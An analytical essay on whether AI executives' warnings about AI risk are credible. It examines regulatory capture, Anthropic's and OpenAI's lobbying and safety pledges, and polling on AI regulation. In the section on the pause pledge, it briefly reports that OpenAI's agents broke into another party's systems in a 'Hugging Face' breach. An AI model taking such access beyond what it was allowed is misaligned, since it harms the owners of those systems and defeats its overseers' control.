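The costly act is the strongest evidence, even though only half of the people who knew of a real danger would perform it. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between its probability if the danger is real and its probability if it is not. That ratio is 5 to 1 for the costly act, 4 to 1 for the scientist and only 4 to 3 for the executive. The 0.1 probability of the costly act when there is no real danger has to allow for honest mistakes as well as pretense, since people sometimes give up fortunes for beliefs that turn out to be wrong.

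Two voters might both start out thinking there is a 30% chance that the danger is real, and agree that Amodei would warn about a real danger with probability 0.8. One thinks he would warn about a danger that wasn't real with probability 0.2, and the other puts that probability at 0.6. After they read the same essay, the first puts the chance that the danger is real at 63% and the second at 36%. They could argue about AI at length without realizing that they disagree only about Amodei. A third voter, who thinks he would issue the warning with probability 0.8 whether or not the danger is real, should stay at 30%.

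That third voter has dismissed the warning completely and still thinks there is a 30% chance of danger. It is a mistake to conclude that a warning is false because the speaker would have given it anyway, since a worthless warning should not change what people believe.

The same reasoning applies to reassurances. Jensen Huang, for instance, sells chips, which gives him a reason to play down the danger. If a listener puts the chance of danger at 30%, and thinks Huang would offer reassurance with probability 0.9 if there were no danger and 0.7 if there were, his reassurance should lower her estimate only to 25%.

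If the same commercial incentive moves ten executives to issue the same warning, the later warnings add little evidence to the first. A listener who treated the ten as independent witnesses, each with the 4-to-3 ratio, would raise her estimate from 30% to 88%, which is more than the evidence supports. The same problem arises, to a lesser degree, with scientists who have all read the same few papers.

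### Why a call for regulation is hard to interpret

When an executive asks the government to regulate his industry, he seems to be arguing against his own interest, as the criminal did when he asked for stronger law enforcement. Economists have long been suspicious of such requests. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and that it mostly benefits them, partly because it can keep out new competitors. His argument is an early form of the idea of regulatory capture, in which regulation is shaped to serve the regulated firms instead of the public.

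In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, described how such rules win support. His example was the ban on Sunday liquor sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass it. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, benefited because the ban closed their legal competitors on Sundays.

Safety rules can favor large companies because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If testing and paperwork cost $5 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue and 25% for one with $20 million. A company that already does the testing may face hardly any new cost.

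AI executives can answer that the rules they have proposed, such as Altman's licenses and Anthropic's mandatory tests, would apply only to the largest or most capable models. Most startups will never train such a model, so this is a good answer to concerns about them. It is weaker for a startup that hopes to overtake OpenAI, because the startup would need a license just as it became a threat.

A general call for regulation reveals little about an executive's motive, since he could want to restrain either his own company or his rivals. Support for a specific bill is more informative because the text shows which companies it would burden. Support for a provision that would burden the endorser more than its competitors is hard to explain as an attempt at regulatory capture. Anthropic's proposal to let the government block models that fail its tests might be such a provision, since it would put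 the company's most valuable products at risk. A skeptic could reply that a company that helped design the tests would expect to pass them.

### The charges of capture and advertising

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar," made the best-known accusation of regulatory capture on October 14, 2025. He wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem."

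Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder and head of policy at Anthropic. Clark wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). He compared AI to "a real and mysterious creature" that people would have to acknowledge before they could tame it, and said that companies should be open about what they were building (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

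A more careful critic could build a serious case on Sacks's post. Frightened voters ask for laws. Legislators who know little about AI ask the companies that know most for help, and those companies recommend the procedures they already follow. The resulting laws cost them little, while smaller companies have to hire lawyers and testers, and may have to satisfy several states at once. Once an agency exists, it depends on the large companies for information and later, perhaps, for jobs. All of this can happen without anyone lying. Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists were different people, but the founder of an AI company can be both, because he may sincerely believe that only careful companies should build powerful AI while owning a large share of a company he considers careful.

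This version is harder to refute than an accusation of bad faith, because it does not depend on whether Amodei and Clark mean what they say. It is also a better objection to particular laws than to the warnings, since a law could entrench Anthropic even if everything Clark fears is true.

Sacks, a venture capitalist, also has an interest, because light regulation may make investments in startups more valuable. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, summarized Sacks's core claim as saying that safety talk is merely a commercial tactic, and called it a convenient line for accelerationists, people who want AI to develop faster. Anyone who discounts Clark's essay because Anthropic might profit from it should discount Sacks's post for the same reason.

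Other critics say the warnings are a kind of advertising. In Alexander's summary of this view, an AI smart enough to kill everyone must be smart enough to handle a customer's business. The warnings may also suggest that only a few companies can build the technology safely, which Axios calls an effective message for raising money. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, told Axios that the talk was "part fundraising" and partly a way for the companies to justify their existence. Amodei's usual argument for Anthropic could serve both purposes. He says a responsible company should build the most powerful AI before less careful competitors do, which gives investors a reason to worry about AI and a reason to fund Anthropic.

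Alexander describes a related complaint, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. Such talk could have this effect whatever the executives intended, so the complaint applies as much to journalists and legislators as to the companies.

The advertising theory does not easily explain why so few companies advertise this way. Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia also sell AI or the chips that run it, and their chief executives have mostly played down the danger. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *Wired* in June 2023 that he was not at all worried about the arrival of human-level AI. Perhaps frightening talk helps sales only for a company that presents itself as more careful than its rivals. Even then, the company is betting on one group of buyers, and its warnings may lead voters to demand rules it does not want.

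### Replies from the record and from independent scientists

Some of the executives voiced concern about AI before they had AI products to sell. Alexander points to the transcript of an October 2013 debate about AI safety strategy. Amodei took part in it before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, when he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he worked mainly on safety and hoped companies could be made to cooperate. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

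Statements like these are better evidence of sincerity than anything the two men say today. Amodei made his in 2013, before Anthropic existed, so he could hardly have been addressing its investors. Listeners are right to give weight to words that a speaker had no reason to aim at them, and experiments suggest that they do. Macmillan's textbook describes a 1962 study by Elaine Walster and Leon Festinger in which participants listened in on two graduate students. The conversation changed more minds when participants believed the students didn't know anyone was listening.

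Alexander also cites a *New Yorker* account of OpenAI in 2017. Page Hedley, a policy adviser whom Amodei had hired, proposed that AI companies form a coalition to avoid a dangerous race. As Hedley remembers it, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, could not see how this would help the company beat its competitors and kept asking how to raise more money. This is one man's recollection, but it suggests that safety talk was not an obvious way to raise money.

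The early record rebuts the charge that the executives invented their fears to make money, but it doesn't show that the fears are well founded. It may even strengthen the suspicion of a knowledge bias, since people who had already decided that AI was dangerous went on to found companies on that premise. It also doesn't explain why an executive's emphasis changes, as Altman's did between his Senate appearances in 2023 and 2025, because someone can hold a belief for ten years and still mention it more often when it is useful.

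Independent scientists are a better answer to the suspicion of a knowledge bias. Alexander cites a 2024 survey, by Grace and colleagues, of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics without a company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Hinton and Bengio, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, are also independent. Yann LeCun, who shared computer science's Turing Award with them, is not worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion, the opposite of what the advertising theory predicts.

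Alexander overstates the independence of some of these witnesses. He says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but he also reports that Hinton left a job at Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. Hinton's resignation may be better evidence than lifelong independence would have been, because he gave something up. The survey is stronger evidence that worry about the danger is common outside the companies than that the danger is real, because researchers can share a mistake, and those who study AI may have their own reasons to think it very important.

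Alexander concludes that the stories about corporate plots are "clearly false." His evidence is strong against the claim that executives invented the danger, but much weaker against critics who accept that Amodei is sincere and object to the laws he favors. Fear of AI in 2013 is not evidence that a particular licensing scheme would be fair to Anthropic's competitors in 2026, and 1,580 researchers can worry about extinction without supporting any particular bill.

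## Whether the companies' conduct matches their words

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit," and claimed in November that the company had often given up revenue, or a large part of its commercial lead, for its mission. Outsiders can check such claims against what the companies have lobbied for, funded and postponed, and what they gave up each time.

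OpenAI and Anthropic have made the most promises, so they have had the most chances to break them. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who says existing laws are enough, has made few promises that critics could accuse him of breaking. Comparing words with conduct therefore makes companies that promise nothing look better, and it cannot show which company is safest.

### Positions on state bills

California's SB 1047 was the first serious test of the 2023 calls for regulation. The bill passed the legislature in August 2024 and covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and they could have been taken to court if it caused a catastrophe.

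OpenAI opposed SB 1047, although fifteen months earlier Sam Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency, which would have been stricter than the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would slow innovation and that the federal government should set such rules. Former OpenAI employees Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders replied in a public letter that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it."

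Kwon had a point, since Altman had asked for a national or global agency, never a Californian one. But Congress had passed no such law, and a company that accepts only federal rules faces none until Congress acts. In March 2025 OpenAI went further and asked the White House to relieve AI companies of the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. An insincere company would have taken the same positions, because they placed no burden on OpenAI, but a sincere company might also have taken them to avoid complying with fifty different laws.

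In July 2024 Anthropic declined to support California's SB 1047 unless legislators changed it. Among other things, it asked that the state not penalize a company before any harm had occurred. Legislators made several of the changes, and on August 21 Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," adding that he was not certain. The letter stopped short of endorsing it. Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk urged California to pass it, although it would have covered his own AI company. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

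A year later Anthropic did endorse a California bill, SB 53, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The bill is a transparency law without the liability provisions that companies had disliked in SB 1047. Anthropic pointed out that it already did much of what the bill required, so complying would take little extra work. The endorsement drew political criticism five weeks later, when David Sacks attacked Anthropic for the "state regulatory frenzy". OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies that met certain federal or European commitments as complying with California's rules.

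These two bills suggest that Anthropic's support grew as the burden shrank, but its position on an Illinois bill is harder to attribute to self-interest than its endorsement of SB 53. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* reports that Anthropic opposed SB 3444, which would shield OpenAI from responsibility for large-scale harms that its models caused, and that OpenAI supported it. The bill would presumably have protected Anthropic too, though opposing it risked little if it was unlikely to pass. OpenAI's support is hard to reconcile with Kwon's argument, because the company had said that rules for advanced AI belonged in Washington and then backed a state bill that would limit its own liability.

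### The bill Anthropic drafted

In 2025 some members of Congress tried to preempt state regulation of AI, which means overriding it with federal law, and offered no federal safety rules in exchange. Amodei publicly opposed them, but his company's later position was less clear.

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the bill's terms. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the framework the company had advocated since June, so it is fair to compare the draft with that framework.

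In June Anthropic had proposed letting the government block a model that failed tests for four dangers. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Automated AI research, the fourth danger on the June list, was not a ground for blocking. AI companies could pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results. The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

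Many AI safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's leaked draft bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, quotes the phrase "viscerally angry." Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than a bill already before Congress and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

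Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a long post on X. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces much of it and disputes it point by point. Their main disagreements were these:

| Subject | Cimino's defense | Mowshowitz's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | The Commerce Department should ask a federal court, which could act quickly in an emergency. The power needs a guard against abuse, and the government would keep its other national security powers. | Some AI disasters are irreversible, so the government must be able to stop a model first and argue in court later. |
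| Size of the risk | The thresholds came from California law, and it is probably time to reconsider them. | They were always a compromise, and the Hugging Face incident has since strengthened the case for lower ones. |
| State laws | Only a very strong federal standard should override them, and the override should be narrow. Anthropic would revise the text. | The draft was not a very strong federal standard. |

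Cimino's defense of the thresholds is the most convincing, because safety advocates had supported the California law. He also had a practical reason to include preemption, since some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that lets states add their own. A bipartisan House draft in June had proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

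His explanation of the draft as a whole is weaker. He said the draft did not include everything Anthropic would ultimately like to see in law, partly because some of the ideas were so new. Mowshowitz replied that a company that circulates a bill is showing legislators what it will settle for. The secrecy also counts against Anthropic, because it asked for less in a draft meant for a few congressional offices than in its statements to the public.

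Amodei later said that he had not read the draft and that his staff had gone beyond their task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). If so, he did not knowingly say one thing and ask for another, but his essays are an unreliable guide to what Anthropic's lobbyists request.

By November 30 his public position was firmer. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that any federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling." He thought states should be free to go further in most areas, and a company that complied should remain liable for harm caused by its carelessness. The revised draft will show whether Anthropic's lobbyists now ask for the same thing.

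### Political money

In August 2025 a group of technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot coordinate with candidates). It began with more than $100 million in commitments. The backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The super PAC says it wants a single national framework for AI and opposes a patchwork of state laws.

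The New Republic contrasts Brockman's millions with OpenAI's white paper proposing a public fund to share the gains from AI. His money contrasts more sharply with OpenAI's stance on New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI expressed support for the act when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. Leading the Future had already chosen the act's sponsor, Assemblyman Alex Bores, as its first target in a congressional race.

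The Brockmans gave their own money, so OpenAI can say that it did not pay to defeat the author of a law it praised. The distinction is real, but it may not reassure voters. OpenAI gave up nothing by welcoming a law that had already passed, while Brockman's expensive donations indicate what one of its top leaders wants.

Anthropic funded the opposing side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Anthropic raised $30 billion the same month, so the gift was less than 0.1% of its new capital. An insincere company could easily have afforded that, especially if it expected the resulting laws to burden its rivals more than itself. The gift shows that Anthropic wanted more regulation than Leading the Future's donors did, but it doesn't show why.

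### The pause pledge

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules for its own models. The company promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It explained that if a careful developer stopped while careless ones carried on, the world could be less safe. Many people in the industry see the same problem. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the petition AI company employees signed in July, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the technology.

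The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already had competitors. A promise to pause matters most when it is hardest to keep, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as competition intensified. A company that never meant to keep such a promise could have made it in 2023, when a pause was a distant prospect, and dropped it in 2026, but a sincere company that changed its mind would have acted in much the same way.

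This history should make listeners cautious about newer promises like these. Amodei wrote in November that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable," but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He gave no criteria for reaching that conclusion, and Anthropic itself would decide whether they had been met.

OpenAI has halted its model training at least once. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced the halt. This is weak evidence of caution, because almost any company would stop to fix a security failure after its agents had broken into someone else's systems.

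### The six-week training delay

Amodei said Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, mainly to improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend, and the security of its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. He said the delay did not follow an incident. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

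In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the six weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Outsiders can't settle the question because they don't know what Anthropic's schedule would have been without the pause.

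Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects from teams that make models more capable. This change is harder to explain away, because those employees' time is expensive and the company could have used it to get ahead.

Investors do not seem to have minded the announcement. Anthropic had gone public on November 19, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #86*). On the morning of the announcement, its shares were up about 8%, to $98.85 (Parekh 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). If the $1.5 trillion valuation was based on the offer price of $83 a share, the rise added roughly $130 billion to the company's value. Other news may have contributed, and Anthropic could not have known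 beforehand how the market would respond. But a company that cared only about its share price would have had no reason to regret the announcement.

The delay may also do little for safety. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimated that it would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods during the six weeks, and the model they start training in January will benefit.

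The estimate of two or three days measures only what the public gains from the delay. A company can lose customers by launching a product six weeks late, even if the delay hardly slows the technology. So the modeling gives little reason to call Amodei insincere, though it does give good reason to doubt that the delay will make anyone much safer.

Lifland expects more from Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research. He estimates that if the company kept this up throughout the period of fastest progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two results are not independent.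 These delays are well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide.

Amodei wants the law to make every company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model, and Anthropic has accepted a wait between a sixth and a quarter as long. That is a modest sacrifice, but Anthropic is making it while its competitors can still use their new models immediately.

### What insiders and critics say

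When Jacob Coxon left the industry in September, he complained that the safety work at Anthropic and OpenAI was inadequate, but did not accuse either company of faking it (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He thought that researchers at both companies could see the dangers and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making that decision alone.

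In the most striking reply, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. He was speaking for himself, and his words were not good publicity for the company, so they are good evidence that fear of AI inside Anthropic is real. They are also a reason not to rely on the company, because if he and Coxon are right, its staff mean what they say and are building the technology anyway, without knowing how to make it safe.

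David Robinson, a senior safety employee who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned soon afterward. He had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken," according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Someone in Robinson's job would have known a lot about how the company weighed safety against speed, but people who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees with that knowledge.

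On October 8 Yoshua Bengio published an appeal titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies." The obvious objection is that less cautious people would replace those who left. Amodei's November essay unintentionally provides an argument for Bengio's position. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that the companies then almost always take more interest in those practices. If so, companies may also respond to the reasons employees give for leaving.

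The broadest attack on Anthropic came on November 18, the day before its shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, which had organized the 2023 statement on extinction risk that Amodei signed, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its central sentence begins, "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." The first signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. Some wanted AI development to stop, while others, such as Guillaume Verdon, wanted it to go faster. A few had business interests in AI, but the signatories had no obvious selfish motive in common.

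*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the organizers' three charges against Anthropic: that it warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that it weakened its pause commitments in February, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

The charge about investors is the most serious because Anthropic profits from the activity it warns against. Amodei partly answers it in his essay, published twelve days after the statement. He writes that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence over other companies' safety practices, but concedes that it also speeds the field up. This defense works only if the influence outweighs the acceleration, and nobody has measured whether it does.

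Anthropic did weaken its pause commitments, but it published the new policy, so the statement's claim that it did so "quietly" is unfair. The lobbying charge is partly true. Anthropic asked for a narrower SB 1047 and circulated a weak federal draft, but it also endorsed SB 53 and opposed the liability shield in Illinois.

None of the charges shows that Anthropic is less safe than OpenAI, Google or Meta. The organizers singled it out because it presents itself as the safe company, which is a fair reason to hold it to its own standard. A reader could sign the statement and still prefer that Anthropic, rather than one of its competitors, lead AI development.

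Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, objects more to the arrangement than to Amodei himself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it called for a slowdown. A slowdown that bound every company equally might keep Anthropic in the lead, but as the leader it also has the most to lose if legislators do what it asks.

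### Statements and conduct compared

| Statement | Conduct | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Altman asks the Senate for a licensing agency (2023) | OpenAI opposes SB 1047, seeks relief from state bills and backs a liability shield in Illinois | OpenAI's general support for regulation did not extend to a strict state law. |
| OpenAI supports the RAISE Act as it becomes law (2025) | Brockman helps to fund a super PAC that targets the act's sponsor | The company's words and its president's money went in opposite directions. |
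| Anthropic promises to pause if safety falls behind (2023) | It drops its unilateral commitments to pause (2026) | Anthropic withdrew the promise as keeping it became more expensive. |
| Anthropic proposes letting the government block models that fail safety tests (June 2026) | Its draft bill requires an imminent risk and a court order | Anthropic asked for less in private than in public, then agreed to revise the draft. |
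| Amodei promises outside evaluators the access that employees have (September 2026) | Evaluators begin work at Anthropic within weeks | Anthropic kept a promise that outsiders could check. |
| Amodei calls for an industry-wide slowdown (September 2026) | Anthropic delays one training run by at least six weeks, moves more than 100 staff and adopts a 14-day wait | Anthropic acted before its rivals had to, but on a small scale and with no visible harm to its share price. |

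## Whether an industry endorsement changes opinion on regulation

Most voters are more likely to see a headline about the head of an AI company calling for a law than to compare Anthropic's essays with its draft bills. Such headlines may or may not increase support for the law, and nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests this by randomly assigning people to learn that an AI executive supports a regulation. The nearest evidence comes from focus groups in the summer of 2026, in which liberals found executives' warnings fairly convincing but conservatives did not.

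### Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei

Engagious, an American firm that tests messages for businesses and advocacy groups, describes two rounds of groups on AI in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). The rounds took place on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20. The participants were conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about a script as they listen to it, so researchers can see which sentences win them over.

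The July script argued that listeners should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who all head AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Over the next few weeks, the full extent of the Hugging Face incident came out, and Engagious replaced the three names in the script with an account of the incident. Most participants in August had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect," and that people no longer saw warnings of future dangers as fearmongering.

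These tests can't establish that a real incident persuades people better than a famous name, because Engagious took out the executives and put in the incident at the same time. Perhaps conservatives disliked hearing from the executives, or perhaps they only wanted an example and would have accepted one from Amodei. A script with both might have done best. In the August script, Engagious also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction and dropped a weak argument that AI makes people dumber, and either change could have helped.

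Engagious did not randomly assign people to scripts, and news about AI continued between the two rounds. It doesn't report the number of participants or the dial scores. Focus groups rarely have more than about a dozen members, so two or three talkative skeptics can change the result.

Engagious does not name a client, but in its summary it calls the optimistic script the "opposition" and announces a compelling case for "safety guardrails," so whoever paid for the work probably wanted regulation. That client had good reason to want its own arguments ranked accurately, since it would presumably use the best ones, but less reason to give the other side a strong script. The finding that the optimistic arguments were weak is therefore less reliable than the finding that the executives' warnings failed with conservatives.

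The July script also used the executives only to warn of the danger, so it tested their warnings and not an endorsement of regulation. Engagious now recommends arguing that government has to act because the companies do not take safety seriously. It would be awkward to combine that argument with an appeal to the authority of the people who run those companies.

### People who want rules without fearing catastrophe

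Engagious also asked participants about six policies:

- testing of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- mandatory reporting of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centers

In July, participants supported these policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, including conservatives, whom the executives had failed to frighten. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly.

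Larger surveys also find support for regulation among people who are not afraid of AI. In early 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Among those who expected AI's effects to be very negative, 83% held this view, compared with 43% of those who expected them to be very positive.

An endorsement can add little support to the most popular rules. *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,690 adults by the polling firm Verasight. It found that 89% wanted AI companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and the same share wanted independent reviews of those systems. Even if Altman persuaded every remaining American, support for either rule could rise by only 11 points. An endorsement could matter more when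 a bill is divisive, or when voters like a rule but don't care much whether Congress passes it.

Executives' influence on public opinion may not depend on trust in their companies. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found no significant association between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI. Support was higher among people who thought AI was very risky and among those who knew more about it. If these correlations are causal, an executive would build more support for regulation by convincing people that AI is risky than by convincing them that the company is trustworthy. But people who already want regulation may be more likely to describe AI as risky.

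The finding that people who worry about AI's risks tend to support regulation seems to conflict with what Engagious saw in July. Both results can be true if support comes from worry about ordinary risks. Participants in the dial tests first heard about jobs, harm to children, privacy and data centers. A conservative who found an AI takeover absurd could have supported a law because of any of these.

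Tests of different themes suggest the same thing. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilize them, and existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. The blog post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomized trial of 3,467 British adults that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026. Human extinction was again the least effective subject, scoring 14 out of 100 for willingness to act. Neither test varied the speaker, and willingness to campaign is not the same as support for a law. But the results offer another explanation for conservatives' response in July, which is that any speaker might have struggled with that subject. Amodei might have done better with his warning about entry-level jobs.

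### What happened after the real statements

Poll questions vary too much in wording to show whether opinion changed after each of the many statements executives have made since 2023. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. The share of adults who said AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%, and every pollster worded the question differently. A 22-point spread could easily hide a change of three or four points after the September calls for a slowdown.

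Asking the same question in August and October would solve this problem, but not the problem of other news in between.

Trippenbach and colleagues examined online searches. After the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which Altman and Amodei had signed, searches for "AI extinction" remained extremely low. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. This suggests that the statement did not make many people curious about regulation. This is weaker evidence about their opinions, since a person can read a headline and decide that the government should act without searching for anything. Trippenbach and colleagues also want campaigners to talk less about extinction, so they had a reason to notice data that made the statement look ineffective.

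When people are questioned immediately before and after seeing a warning, other news has little chance to affect their answers. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes a 2023 study that did this with 500 American and Dutch participants in ten groups of 50. They read an article or watched a video about the danger of AI, and one of the videos was a warning from Musk. The participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

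The study had no control group, so some of that rise may have come from participants who guessed what the researchers hoped to see. It also can't isolate the speaker's effect, because the items differed in argument, length and format as well as speaker. In the comments below the summary, one reader suggested that a CNN clip had worked so well because it featured the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was famous and not politically divisive. Another replied that most of the clip was an interview with a documentary filmmaker, and that an article mainly about Hawking had produced unremarkable results.

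### Experiments that change the messenger

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) presented the same arguments with different sources. They recruited 2,142 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly divided them into five groups. Two groups read that AI could greatly reduce the energy that buildings use, and two read that AI might use as much electricity as an entire country. In each pair, both texts gave the same figures, but one cited scientific research and the other cited a news article. The fifth group read nothing.

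The texts' content strongly affected what people believed about AI and the environment. On a scale from −100 to 100, the optimistic texts raised people's view of AI's environmental impact by about 21 points, and the pessimistic texts lowered it by about 29. The cited source made almost no difference. Pessimistic texts lowered the score by 28 points when they cited a scientist and by 30 when they cited the news.

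Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less. The pessimistic texts raised it by 5.4 points on a scale of the same length, from an average of about 42 in the group that read nothing. The optimistic texts lowered it by 4.2 points, which could have been chance. The 5.4-point rise is also less certain than it may appear, because Brodeur and colleagues tested only for an effect in the direction they had predicted. In the usual two-sided test, it would have fallen just short of the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

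For AI executives, the gap between 29 points and 5 may be the most important result in the study. People can change their minds about a danger without changing their minds much about the law. An executive who gives a frightening interview may therefore win much less support for a bill than the reaction to the interview suggests.

Brodeur and colleagues concluded that the messenger had little impact, which is better supported for beliefs about the environment than for support for regulation. The scientist's pessimistic text raised support for regulation by 7.6 points. The effect was 5.4 points when the scientist's and journalist's versions were combined, so the journalist's version must have raised support by only about 3.3 points, assuming the groups were of similar size. The study's published p-values imply a margin of error of about six points on the difference between the two, so the scientist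 may have been anywhere from no more persuasive than the journalist to ten points more persuasive.

The two sources were also hard to tell apart. The texts named nobody and differed by a few words, and the news article itself reported research. Neither source stood to gain from regulation. The study found that readers paid little attention to a small difference between two neutral sources, which is weak evidence that they would ignore Elon Musk's name.

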